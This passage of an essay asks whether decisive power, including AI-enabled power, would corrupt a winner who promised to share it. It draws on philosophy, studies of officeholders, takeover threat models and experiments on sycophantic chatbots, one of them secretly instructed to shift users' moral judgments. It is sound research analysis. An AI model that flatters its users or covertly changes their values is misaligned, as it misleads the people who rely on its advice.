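Foulk, who studies management, studied power in real workplaces. On some days, participants did something to make themselves feel powerful. On those days, they reported being more abusive to their coworkers and thought that others were ruder to them. A workplace is a more natural setting than a laboratory, but the study relies on people's own accounts. The difference between days suggests a temporary effect, because a lasting change in values should have carried over into the ordinary days.

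The pay experiments closely resemble decisive power in one way, because the followers couldn't refuse, retaliate or find out who had taken their money. But the leaders couldn't use their power to get more of it or refuse to give it up, and they had no flatterers around them and no enemies waiting for them to step down. The researchers chose the options and could have ended the session at any time. A student who takes $10 from a stranger without much thought may still be horrified at the idea of taking over a country.

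The experiments are better evidence of how weakly a stated standard can bind people than of how deeply power changes them. Ordinary students became leaders by chance, and many still did what they had said a responsible leader wouldn't do. Whatever the cause, this should worry anyone who relies on a contender's sincere statement of principle.

Bendahan and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help show whether power changes a leader's incentives or her values. A leader would keep the same follower and the same options for dealing with him, while gaining new followers and options elsewhere. If she started taking more from the first follower, a bigger prize or less harm per person couldn't explain it, because neither would have changed in that relationship. The researchers could then take away the extra power and see whether she went back to her old behavior. If she didn't, that would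 be evidence of value drift, though drift produced in an hour might fade within days. To study changes that take years, researchers have to observe people who hold real office, and those people weren't assigned power at random.

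## Arguments that office corrupts, and studies of people who hold it

Philosophers and politicians argued about what office does to people long before anyone tried to measure it. Some thought power only gives people new opportunities, while others thought it changes the people who hold it, though we tend to remember them as agreeing that power corrupts.

### The shepherd's ring

In the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato has his brother Glaucon tell the story now known as the ring of Gyges. A shepherd finds a gold ring that can make him invisible. He gets himself sent to the royal court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and predicts that the just man would soon behave like the unjust one.

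Glaucon assumes that nearly everyone would like more than a fair share, and that most people hold back only because others might catch them. A ring that makes its wearer invisible removes that risk without changing the desire. Socrates spends much of the dialogue replying that injustice damages the unjust man's own soul, so anyone who understood this would behave justly even with the ring. Such a person would keep a promise to share power even if nobody could punish them for breaking it.

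In Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, the ring makes a shepherd invisible, so he can do wrong without facing punishment or shame. A winner of decisive AI power that openly breaks its promise also escapes punishment, but it may still care about the shame.

David Hume also wrote about opportunity, but he had a kinder view of people. In his 1741 essay "Of the Independency of Parliament", he endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man a knave who cares only about his private interest. He found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics, which is false in fact." He thought this was because people behave worse in parties than alone. A man's concern for his honor usually restrains him, but a party member can count on his own side's approval for anything that helps it, and soon learns to despise the other side's complaints. An assembly also decides by majority,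 so it acts selfishly as soon as most of its members do.

Hume's maxim provides a safety margin. In the 100-unit example, Hume would want a penalty large enough to deter a completely selfish winner, even if he expected a fairly generous one.

### Acton's letter and Kant's philosophers

In April 1887, the historian Lord Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman whose history of the papacy he thought too lenient. Acton rejected the idea that historians should presume popes and kings innocent. He thought any presumption should be against people with power, and should grow stronger as their power grew, because "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

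In the next sentence, which people quote less often, Acton wrote that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence and no authority. If so, authority can't be what made those who had none bad. Perhaps bad men are more likely to become great, which would be a selection effect. Acton believed that authority then made them worse, but his evidence was his reading of history, where the two effects are very hard to tell apart.

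Immanuel Kant made a narrower claim in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), that having power inevitably corrupts "the free judgment of reason." He therefore did not share Plato's hope that philosophers would become kings, nor did he expect it to happen. He wanted rulers to let philosophers speak publicly and to listen to them.

Kant's ruler may still want justice but be convinced by weak arguments for staying in charge. Power would then have distorted his beliefs, even if his values hadn't changed. A winner of decisive AI power might announce that it has thought hard about the large questions and no longer needs an assembly, but be unable to tell whether it reached that conclusion through good reasoning.

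### Where the two kinds of argument meet

James Madison wanted protection against both dangers. In *Federalist* 51 (1788), an essay supporting the new American Constitution, he proposed giving the officials in each branch of government the means and the motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. This arrangement works on people whose desires never change, as long as they are ambitious and have rivals of similar strength.

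In *Federalist* 57, Madison also raised a concern about character. He wrote that a constitution should find wise and virtuous rulers and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. He favored frequent elections partly because representatives would have to think about losing power before the feelings they brought to office could be "effaced by the exercise of power." A short term therefore keeps representatives aware that they could soon be voted out, and it leaves less time for their character to change. Madison also expected them to feel some gratitude to the people for electing them, apart from any interest in being reelected.

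The sociologist Robert Michels described both processes at work in the same people. For *Political Parties* (1911), he studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because they were committed to democracy. He reasoned that if a few leaders came to dominate even these parties, the same would probably happen anywhere. A large party needs full-time officials, who acquire skills and contacts that ordinary members lack and become hard to replace. A factory worker who becomes an official also gets a salary and falls out of practice at his old trade, so losing his post would ruin him. He then has good reason to avoid a leadership contest even if his politics haven't changed.

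But Michels also thought power changed these leaders psychologically. They came to enjoy it, to regard their posts as theirs by right, and to treat criticism of themselves as an attack on the party. One could separate the two causes by offering the former worker a generous pension if he loses a contest for his post. If he then agrees to the contest, he was mostly worried about money. If he still refuses, he may have come to want the office itself.

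The same idea applies to the other arguments. Suppose someone could take office without changing what they stood to gain or lose by each action.

| Argument | Expected result with incentives held constant |
|---|---|
| Glaucon | Officeholders behave like everyone else |
| Hume | Officeholders behave like everyone else, except where a party shields them from shame |
| Acton | Officeholders behave worse, and the most powerful behave worst |
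| Kant | Officeholders reason worse about their own power, whatever they do with it |
| Madison | Officeholders behave somewhat worse the longer they stay |
| Michels | Leaders cling to office less once they have another living, but some still cling |

### Zambian politicians who almost won

No comparison of officeholders with other people is perfect outside a laboratory, but a game comes fairly close because both groups can play it by the same rules. Enemark and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, recruited Zambian politicians in and out of office to play games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to repay good treatment. In a well-known game of this type, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to send back. A purely selfish second player would send back nothing.

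Enemark and colleagues studied the effect of holding office by comparing candidates who had narrowly won an election with candidates who had narrowly lost, a method called regression discontinuity design. A few votes can depend on chance events such as the weather, so the two groups should have been much alike before the election. Comparing politicians with other citizens would show little about the effect of office, because unusual people may go into politics. Comparing all winners with all losers would be only slightly better, because a candidate who wins by a landslide may have done so by being unusually good at returning favors.

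Politicians who had won were more reciprocal than those who had lost. Selection can't easily explain this, because the losers had also chosen politics and had come very close to winning. The study is therefore good evidence that office changes how people behave, though not toward plain selfishness.

It is less clear that office changed what the winners wanted. A politician who regularly trades favors might return money out of habit, or because she wants to be known for repaying favors. The study also compares winners with losers, so part of the difference could come from defeat making the losers less inclined to repay people. The winners played while still in office, so their behavior might have returned to normal after they left.

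Reciprocity can also do harm. Enemark and colleagues note that bribes depend on it, as do legislative bargains and help for constituents. In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had community leaders and citizens in northern Mozambique play a game in which citizens could offer the leaders bribes. Citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had separately seen taking community money, and those leaders were likely to repay them. A leader who took a bribe and did nothing in return would have been less reciprocal but arguably less harmful.

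A winner more inclined to reciprocate might feel that it owed something to a rival that had held off attacking because of the winner's promise. But it might feel that it owed much more to the investors, generals and officials who helped it win, some of whom would rather it didn't share power.

### Repaying favors on the way out

Politicians may repay favors only to get more of them. *The Preference for Reciprocity in Congress* (Fong, 2023) tested this by studying American legislators who were about to leave office and could expect little from their colleagues afterwards.

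In a survey experiment, 134 state legislators and 134 legislative staffers read about an imaginary Senator Armstrong, who would soon leave office and had to vote on money for Senator Baker's district. Participants thought Armstrong was more likely to support the money if Baker had recently voted for one of Armstrong's bills. However, they were predicting a colleague's behavior, and their predictions might be wrong.

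Fong then looked at real votes by members of Congress who had lost their seats and didn't go on to lobbying or similar jobs. They backed their party's position more often if a fundraising group tied to the party's leader had spent heavily on their last campaign. In another analysis, legislators appointed to a prestigious committee became more loyal to the party, but this loyalty weakened after the leader who had appointed them left office. Someone who only wanted future favors would have had as much reason to please the new leader.

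This is encouraging evidence against the idea that politicians keep their bargains only while somebody can reward or punish them. Fong can't tell whether legislators learned to value reciprocity in Congress or arrived with that value, but thinks they probably arrived with it, because ordinary people value reciprocity too. The Zambian result suggests that holding office can strengthen the value, so legislators may have arrived with it and come to hold it more strongly in Congress.

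Like a winner, a departing legislator has escaped most of her colleagues' hold over her. But she is leaving power anyway, and she gives up far less by voting with her party once more than a winner would by sharing power. She may also be loyal to a patron rather than to the public. Fong mentions Senator Lamar Alexander, who had already announced his retirement when he cast the deciding vote against calling witnesses in President Trump's impeachment trial. News stories attributed the vote to his long friendship with Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader.

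### Getting rich in office

Complaints about corrupt politicians are usually about money. In *MPs for Sale*, Eggers and Hainmueller (2009) examined the estates of British members of Parliament (MPs) who entered the House of Commons between 1950 and 1970 and had since died. They compared these MPs with losing candidates, especially in close races. Conservative MPs died almost twice as rich as similar Conservatives who had lost, but the researchers detected no financial gain for Labour MPs.

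The Conservatives made much of this money from outside jobs, which the rules allowed. Winning a seat more than tripled a Conservative's chance of later becoming a director of a publicly traded company. Eggers and Hainmueller give the example of Nigel Lawson, who resigned as Chancellor of the Exchequer in 1989. Four months later, while still an MP, he joined the board of Barclays Bank for £100,000 a year, about four times his parliamentary pay. The bank's market value rose by nearly £90 million on the afternoon of the announcement.

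Office gave the Conservatives who won an opportunity to make money that those who narrowly lost didn't have. The losers presumably cared about money just as much as the winners, but they ended up with about half as much of it. The difference between the parties is therefore probably not just a matter of Conservatives caring more about money.

Character might still explain why Labour MPs profited less from the same office, but Eggers and Hainmueller think party organization explains it better. A handful of trade unions funded the Labour Party and used their influence to secure the exclusive loyalty of many of its MPs, who then couldn't work for anyone else. Conservative money came from many scattered donors, so Conservative MPs could offer their services to competing firms. This is plausible, but the close elections don't test it, because they decided whether a candidate took office, not which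 party the candidate belonged to.

*On the Returns to Holding Political Office* (Berg, 2020) examines whether a seat on a Swedish local council raises its holder's income. Swedish parties rank their candidates, so Berg could compare the last person on a party's list to get a seat with the next person down, who just missed. Getting a seat did not raise income, either soon after the election or up to 15 years later.

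Berg's data also show that a selection effect can look like a benefit of office. After the 1998 local elections, winning candidates had clearly higher incomes than losing ones, but the gap had been almost as large before the elections.

Differences between the offices may explain the contrast with Britain better than Swedish honesty does. Most Swedish local politicians have other jobs, and ordinary council members spend about eight hours a week on politics. Only about 8% of council members receive full-time or part-time pay for it. In a separate paper on Sweden's national parliament, *Politicians' Payments in a Proportional Party System*, Berg found that office raised incomes, mostly because the pay was relatively high. The financial effect of holding office therefore varied within Sweden. But Britain and Sweden differ in too many ways for anyone to say which rule or custom explains the contrast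 between them.

Brazil offers a better test because its mayors hold the same office in towns with very different safeguards. *The Private Gains from Political Office* (Bastos, 2025) uses candidates' declarations of wealth to compare mayors who narrowly won with their runners-up. On average, both groups' wealth grew by 11% or 12% a year. But in towns with weak institutions, such as those without local oversight councils, mayors' wealth grew by 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year more than that of the runners-up. If a mayor and a runner-up started with equal wealth, and the mayor's grew by 20% a year and the runner-up's by 11%, the mayor would be about 37% richer than the runner-up after a four-year term.

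The lack of a local radio news station made a similar difference, of 6 to 8 points a year. In towns with strong institutions or a local station, mayors gained little or nothing, and sometimes did worse than the runners-up. Mayors in the two kinds of town were similar in characteristics such as age and education, so Bastos doubts that voters in well-monitored towns were simply choosing better people.

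Some doubt remains, because records of age and education don't measure integrity, and well-monitored towns may differ from the others in unrecorded ways. The candidates also report their own wealth. Brazil's electoral authority can check their declarations against tax records, but a corrupt mayor in a town with a good radio station has more reason than one elsewhere to leave his gains out of both.

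Even so, institutions explain these differences in money better than character does. Glaucon and Hume would have expected much the same, since a mayor who always wanted to be rich will take more when nobody is watching. The studies provide much less evidence about Acton's view, because a bank balance doesn't show whether a mayor has come to love giving orders. They also give some reason to worry about a promise to defer, because a winner with decisive power could close the oversight council and the radio station that a Brazilian mayor has to put up with.

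### The kind of person who gets to the top

Close elections remove most of the selection effect, but if ruthless people are more likely to gain power, their victims suffer all the same.

In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) examined how dominance and prestige relate to dishonesty in five studies with 1,366 participants in total. They measured dominance, a forceful and assertive way of dealing with people, using statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way." They measured prestige by asking participants how much respect and admiration they received. In all five studies, more dominant people were more dishonest, or more willing to excuse dishonesty or break rules. People with more prestige did not show this pattern.

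Study 2 is the most direct test of selection. The researchers asked 179 employees to roll a virtual die five times and report the total. A total of 14 or more would qualify them for another, better-paid study, but the researchers had programmed the rolls to add up to 12. Sixty-three people cheated by claiming at least 14. The reported correlation implies that about 46% of the employees with power at work cheated, compared with about 29% of the others. The powerful employees were also more dominant.

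Kim and Guinote then estimated how well power predicted cheating, with and without the personality measures. When they controlled only for age and gender, the coefficient on power was 0.360 (*p* = 0.029). When they added dominance and prestige, it fell to 0.299 (*p* = 0.082). The result was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate had shrunk by only about a sixth. Its confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to about 0.64, so the data are compatible with power having no effect of its own, or a larger one than the first estimate. That first estimate was also weak evidence, because the model as a whole wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.128).

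In Study 5, members of local Facebook groups in a large European city reported whether they had broken Covid-19 rules. People who supervised others at work reported breaking them slightly more often. Controlling for dominance and prestige lowered the coefficient on power from 0.121 (*p* = 0.035) to 0.103 (*p* = 0.073). In both studies, dominance accounts for some of the link between power and dishonesty, but most of the link remains.

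The researchers measured dominance in people who already had power, and years of supervising others might have made them more forceful. If so, adjusting for dominance would hide some of power's effect on them. Kim and Guinote recognized this problem, and in Studies 3 and 4 they measured dominance at least a week before assigning power at random. People who became managers in a task were, if anything, less ready to excuse cheating, and recalling an experience of power had no detectable effect on how much people cheated. Dominant people still tended to be more dishonest, although in Study 4 this link weakened when the researchers adjusted for how much people wanted to do well.

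Together, the five studies are good evidence that dominant people are more dishonest and also more likely to hold powerful jobs. They don't show that power is harmless, and their stakes were tiny.

A selection effect of this sort would lead to winners with hidden motives more often than chance would. The effect would also depend on how people come to power. Kim and Guinote expect the link between power and dishonesty to be weaker where people take turns in office than where they compete for it. They also cite evidence that dominant people do especially well when groups are competing. A race for decisive AI power would be an extreme case of such competition, so the people running the winning side might be unusually dominant even before power could change them.

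## Whether secure AI power would corrupt or improve its holder

Brazilian mayors have to face elections, and the students who took money from their followers were in charge for about an hour. Decisive AI power could last for the rest of the holder's life, which advances in medicine might make much longer. The holder might need no human workers or soldiers, and might have an AI adviser with more knowledge than any human expert. No one has been in that position, so evidence about smaller kinds of power could mislead us, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

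In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd (2026) accepts that power has tended to corrupt people in the past but argues that secure power "probably purifies." Herd assumes that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, obeys its owner.

Herd's argument starts from the view that most people wish others well at least slightly more than they wish them ill. He includes most powerful people in this, since they usually look after their children and pets and make some attempt at charity. He also thinks that circumstances largely determine how people behave and, over time, what they are like. Past rulers were in bad circumstances because rivals might kill them, advisers lied to them, and they could often get richer only by taking from others. An obedient superintelligence would defeat the rivals, tell the truth and produce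 so much that helping everyone would cost almost nothing. He therefore expects a mildly kind person to behave well in that position, and to become kinder over decades or centuries.

If one powerful person gains control of a superintelligence and keeps it for as long as they want, Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99% and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10%. He says that he has found almost no other close analysis of the subject and that all of this is far too uncertain to bet the future on. He would prefer that nobody build such a system until there are better plans. He defends concentrated power mainly because he thinks giving many people AI that can invent new weapons would be even more dangerous.

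Herd calls an outcome good if, roughly, the people living in it would approve of it, as would many thoughtful people today. A ruler who made everyone rich and never called an assembly could meet that standard. Herd even expects people with secure power to avoid committing to a path in advance, because doing so would limit their freedom. His 90 to 99% estimate therefore doesn't measure how likely a winner is to keep a promise to defer.

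### Nothing to fear

Most monarchs risked death if they lost power, and some risked torture for themselves and their families. This fear gives even a fairly decent ruler a reason to kill rivals and silence critics. If such fear caused much of the cruelty in history, a ruler with nothing to fear should be less cruel.

But fear also makes rulers behave well. Madison wanted representatives to worry about the next election, and Brazilian mayors gained less from office where a local radio station might expose them. Security removes this fear along with the fear that makes rulers brutal, so Herd's argument holds only if the reduction in brutality outweighs the loss of restraint.

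Herd's pseudonymous opponent in a written debate thinks it is smaller. The opponent argues that people have usually fared worse under rulers with more absolute power over them, citing King Leopold II, who was good to Belgians while his regime in the Congo was horrific. Both populations had the same king, so a difference in character can't explain the difference in treatment. The comparison is imperfect, because Leopold also wanted the Congo's rubber. Herd blames the rubber trade, and points out that a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anyone to get rich.

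Other critics doubt that safety improves people. One reader of the debate argued that comfort makes people complacent, and that moral progress often comes through hard work, unpleasant emotions and events that nobody chose. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and faces only the challenges they request. Such a child probably wouldn't grow into a good adult, and an adult with unlimited power might not develop much better.

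Herd replied that he doesn't expect anyone's values to change. He thinks the average person's existing values would produce good results if a superintelligence applied them, because the ruler would only have to tell it to make people's lives better. This may be right, but it is different from the purification argument. If the winner's *a* starts at 0.25 and stays there, security hasn't improved the winner, and the outcome depends much more on who wins.

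Another reader pointed out that plenty of physically safe people still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might try to control culture to stay admired. Herd called this a good point, but thinks that social worries are far milder than the fear of torture, and that the simplest way to be popular is to give people what they want. Experiments in which power made people more generous in public offer him some support. However, a ruler who wants admiration could enjoy giving gifts and still never allow a joint deliberation, because it might conclude that the ruler has been wrong about something important.

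### Centuries to change one's mind

Herd doesn't think the values a ruler starts with matter much in the long run. People rarely prevent themselves from changing their minds, and he doubts that many could hold a grudge for centuries. A vain ruler might make everyone celebrate a holiday in his honor for a thousand years but eventually outgrow his vanity. Herd expects most people to end up close to what he calls libertarian utilitarianism, keeping a lot for their own projects but also wanting other beings to be free and happy.

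Extra time helps only if good changes are more likely than bad ones, or easier to keep. Suppose a ruler has a 2% chance each year of starting the kind of reflection that Herd hopes for, and a 1% chance of doing something that permanently rules it out, such as banning all criticism. After a century, there is about a 95% chance that one of the two has happened. But reflection will have come first in only two-thirds of those cases, and waiting another thousand years won't change that proportion. The reader who worried about complacency made a similar objection, and added that the ruler might first ask the AI to alter the ruler's mind in some odd way.

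The same reader found Herd's endpoint far too specific, and compared his confidence in it to that of a Christian who can't imagine anyone living forever without trying to worship God. The reader argued that many people care much less about having consistent beliefs than philosophers do, and that a ruler with endless entertainment may never feel that anything needs fixing. Herd answered that he had hedged his claims heavily and that everyone should be unsure about them.

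A long reign also removes one of the oldest protections against bad rulers, their death. Mao's successors abandoned many of his policies within a few years of his death. If a winner's values get worse and the winner lives for centuries, no successor will have the chance to reverse the winner's policies in that time.

### When the ruler needs nobody

*Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* warns that AI could make states more stable and more totalitarian than any before them, because whoever controls it will need other people less and less. Herd agrees that this need will disappear but is more hopeful about the result, because he argues that rulers and nobles have mostly caused suffering for practical reasons. Russian serf owners, for example, seem to have been selfish more often than sadistic, and some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced financial ruin. Herd says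 everything he knows about late serfdom comes from asking two AI models, so the example doesn't add much evidence. But his general point is plausible, since a ruler who has robots to do the work has no practical reason to work people to death.

The opponent replies that being useless to a ruler has often been dangerous too. The early United States didn't need Native Americans for their labor, and it drove them off their land. A ruler with endless land could spare some for their favorite creatures, but those might not be humans. A commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* suggests that an uncaring dictator could replace human company with AI companions that are funnier, kinder and more attractive. Another commenter thinks this unlikely, because once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want involves other humans. That is only partly comforting, since some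 rulers want other people to live in fear of them.

Abundance could make even a selfish winner's gifts large. In the earlier example, a winner with 100 units and an *a* of 0.01 would give away about one unit. If AI raised the total to a million units, the same winner would give away about 9,900, or 99 times the original total. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* similarly concludes that most people might be all right even under an extreme dictatorship.

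However, the winner is no kinder than before, since *a* is still 0.01. The calculation also assumes that the winner wants nothing bad for anyone. Herd's opponent points out that powerful people may have a small urge to dominate others as well as a small urge to be charitable. A winner with a million units could give everyone a house with little sacrifice, but could also keep a few thousand people as subjects to humiliate.

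More importantly for a promise to defer, economic growth doesn't make decisions about the large questions any easier to share. For a winner who cares about being in charge, those decisions may be the only thing still hard to give up.

### The kind of winner to expect

If unusual people tend to win, predictions about how a winner would behave should start from their traits rather than the average person's. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson argues that anyone willing to take over the world is more likely than most people to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a habit of manipulating people. Such a person might also be sadistic or want revenge. He tentatively concludes that a takeover by an AI system would be less bad than one by a human.

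He also makes a point in Herd's favor. People with these traits often treat others badly because they gain from it, and a world leader with very advanced technology would have less to gain. Someone who took over might therefore act more morally once their power was secure, because their incentives had changed rather than their values.

Davidson adds that whether someone seizes power depends more on how much they respect the law, other people's freedom and the habit of cooperating than on what they want for the long-term future. If so, a seizure of power is stronger evidence about *h*, the dislike of breaking one's word, than about *a*, the weight on other people. The winner could be quite generous and still be the sort of person who breaks promises. This applies much less to a winner who didn't seize power, such as an elected government whose AI project finished first, although the link between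 dominance and powerful jobs would remain.

Herd accepts part of this. He thinks the powerful are modestly worse than average, and that truly sadistic people are probably less than 1% of humanity but overrepresented among those with power. A commenter on his essay called his view wishful thinking. Ordinary evil, the commenter argued, means being willing to hurt people for a small profit or a little pleasure, so it makes no sense to excuse past rulers because they had something to gain. Herd replied that a ruler needs only more empathy than sadism for the future to be good on average, and that profit won't matter to someone whose AI can outproduce everyone else.

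The critic is right that a person who would steal a purse for ten dollars doesn't become honest by inheriting a fortune, but that person may never steal again, and for most purposes that would be good enough. The danger is that some temptation remains. The obvious one is to keep power itself, because the winner has promised to give it up.

### An adviser that can be told to flatter

Bad information has killed many people. Herd gives the example of a regional party chief in Ryazan who assured the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he could triple meat production. To do it, the region slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. An honest superintelligence would presumably have warned Khrushchev.

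Herd's opponent doubts that rulers would accept such an adviser, because they have always wanted yes-men and would want a yes-man AI too. Its praise could gradually make other people seem less important or less real to them. Herd responds that a very capable AI is unlikely to flatter anyone by accident. The ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked, so believing it would be harder than ordinary self-deception. Still, he admits that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that a ruler might well tell the AI to be softer.

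In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery from today's chatbots affects ordinary users. They first compared 11 AI models with people, using 2,000 posts from an online forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

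In one of their experiments, 800 people chatted with an AI about a real conflict from their own lives. On seven-point scales, those who got a flattering AI were about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. In a separate experiment, flattery had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. A ruler who believes that a superintelligence has no reason to lie may therefore be especially vulnerable to its flattery.

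These people seem to have changed their minds about who was to blame, which is a change in beliefs. It would become value drift only if years of such advice made the ruler care less about the people they had wronged. No experiment has run for years, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who discussed their problems with a flattering AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The shift was small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale compared with people who used a neutral AI. It seemed to come mostly from feeling understood rather than from feeling more certain. A ruler might stop listening to human critics for the same reason, without deciding to silence them.

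The largest of these experiments on decisions, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), gives more reason for hope. Its 1,500 participants faced choices such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the choice with an AI, while others decided without one.

The AI was biased toward whatever the user already favored, offering 63% more arguments for it than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no AI. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart. When the experimenters told the AI to flatter more, this effect shrank, but people still didn't end up further apart than those without AI. Users also found the more flattering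 AI less useful and less enjoyable.

The two findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a frank one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering AI with no AI at all. A flattering adviser may be worse than an honest one and still better than none, because it passes on some facts and counterarguments along with the praise. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn to expect some flattery and discount it. They think it does damage when it exceeds what users expect or when users don't notice it. A ruler might learn to discount flattery too, although many past rulers evidently did not.

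It's also unclear whether a ruler would choose a candid AI. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47. A standard chatbot's scores didn't reliably differ from those of the flattering ones, so people may dislike bluntness more than they enjoy extra praise. A ruler used to obedience might dislike bluntness even more.

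An adviser could also change a ruler's values directly. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above the midpoint of five, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

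Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating for acts the chatbot had urged them to judge leniently fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the chat and was 6.8 at the follow-up. For acts it had urged them to judge strictly, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though these figures cover only 26 people. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one was trying to influence them.

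The study was small. The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by chance when people rate the same thing twice, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. How severely people wanted to punish the acts changed much less consistently, so their moral outlook may not have shifted very deeply. But if a short chat with a present-day chatbot can change people's judgments even this much, years of conversation with a superintelligence could change them far more. One of Herd's critics expects the ruler's philosophy to depend heavily on the adviser's, which could be utilitarian, Confucian or something the AI had invented.

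The people in Hong Kong held no power, so power isn't necessary for this kind of change. Power could still make the change more likely, because a winner would have the world's most persuasive adviser and perhaps nobody who dared to contradict it. Whoever trained the adviser might then have more influence over the future than the winner.

### If power makes the winner better

Herd predicts that the winner's values would drift, but for the better. If he is right, binding a winner to its original values would do harm, for example by stopping it from helping digital minds once it had come to care about them.

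A promise to give away a minimum amount is less of a problem, because it constrains only a winner that wants to give less than the minimum. Suppose a winner has promised 50 of its 100 units, and power raises its *a* from 0.25 to 1. It now wants to give away exactly what it promised. If power raises its *a* further, it can give more.

Sharing power is harder to reconcile with Herd's view. If rivals and fear make rulers cruel, a winner that kept its promise would create rivals and give up the security that was supposed to improve it. A penalty severe enough to deter the winner would also give it something to fear. Someone confident in Herd's account might therefore want the winner to break its promise, at least for the first few decades.

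A commenter on *Alignment to evil* thinks that people become more enlightened with knowledge, not with power. If so, much of the improvement that Herd expects would be reflective change and would come from the adviser. The delegates to an assembly could talk to the same adviser, and should improve for the same reasons. The winner would then have no special claim to decide for everyone, even after a century of reflection.

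If the improvement comes mainly from security instead, only the winner improves, and outsiders have to take its word for that. A winner that had become wiser than any assembly might cancel the deliberation and explain that it was no longer needed. Kant's ruler, his judgment spoiled by power, might do the same, and an adviser trained to please him could help him write a very convincing explanation.

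## Which commitment devices stop which failure

The winner's explanation, however convincing, would matter less if the winner could not cancel the deliberation. An option-removing device takes away the winner's ability to cancel. A penalty device leaves the winner free to choose but attaches a penalty to breaking the promise. A value-guarding device tries to keep power from changing what the winner wants, so that it still wants to keep its promise.

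*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines commitment as making it impossible to back out, or ensuring that you would lose a lot by doing so. Value-guarding devices don't fit that definition, because someone whose values have stayed the same can still back out without losing anything. This section includes them because the other two kinds of device can fail when values change.

### Penalties that outlast victory

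In the 100-unit example, the penalty fell from 0.5 to 0.1 once the contender had won. If the contender finds a device that keeps the penalty at 0.5, that is enough to stop both kinds of winner from breaking the promise. A winner whose *a* was always 0.25 would gain 0.24 by breaking it, and a winner whose *a* has fallen from 1 to 0.1 would gain 0.43.

But the winner may come to feel only part of the penalty. Suppose 0.2 of it is lost resources and 0.3 is disgrace. If power makes the winner stop caring about disgrace, it feels only the 0.2 and breaks its promise, even though the device works exactly as designed.

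A penalty therefore has to survive both the loss of outside enforcers and any change in what the holder cares about. It works only if

P × s × f > G,

where P is the penalty as the contender feels it when it signs, s is the share of it that anyone can still impose after victory, f is the share of that which the winner still minds, and G is what the winner gains, by its later values, from breaking the promise.

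| What changes after signing | s | f | Remaining penalty | Gain (G) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives, but the device survives | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | Keeps the promise |
| Incentives, and most enforcers are gone | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.24 | Breaks it |
| Values, but the winner still minds the penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | Keeps the promise |
| Values, and the winner minds the penalty less | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.43 | Breaks it |
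| Values, and most enforcers are gone too | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.43 | Breaks it |

A bigger penalty could make up for these losses, but in the last row it would have to start at about 5.4 instead of 0.5.

Concern for reputation is a weak safeguard against changed incentives, because a winner may never need anyone's trust again. It may work better against changed values, since merely feeling powerful didn't make participants in laboratory research care less about their reputations. But it also gives a contender with a hidden motive a good reason to behave well until it wins, which makes the motive harder to spot.

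Fines, trials and trade bans already work poorly against powerful offenders. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, explain why lawsuits and prosecutions do little to restrain governments. Officials often have legal immunity, their employer may pay the damages, a friendly president can pardon them, and the government can outspend whoever sues it. Legal systems therefore rely mostly on preventing abuses, through injunctions, multiple vetoes and rules on who may hold office.

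Sanctions also restrain rulers indirectly, by frightening the people who carry out their orders. A general may refuse to break up the assembly because he could later stand trial for it. AI agents that do whatever their owner wants are not deterred by prison or disgrace. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines went along with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. A winner with an AI workforce would not face this restraint, even if its rivals were still strong enough to hold trials.

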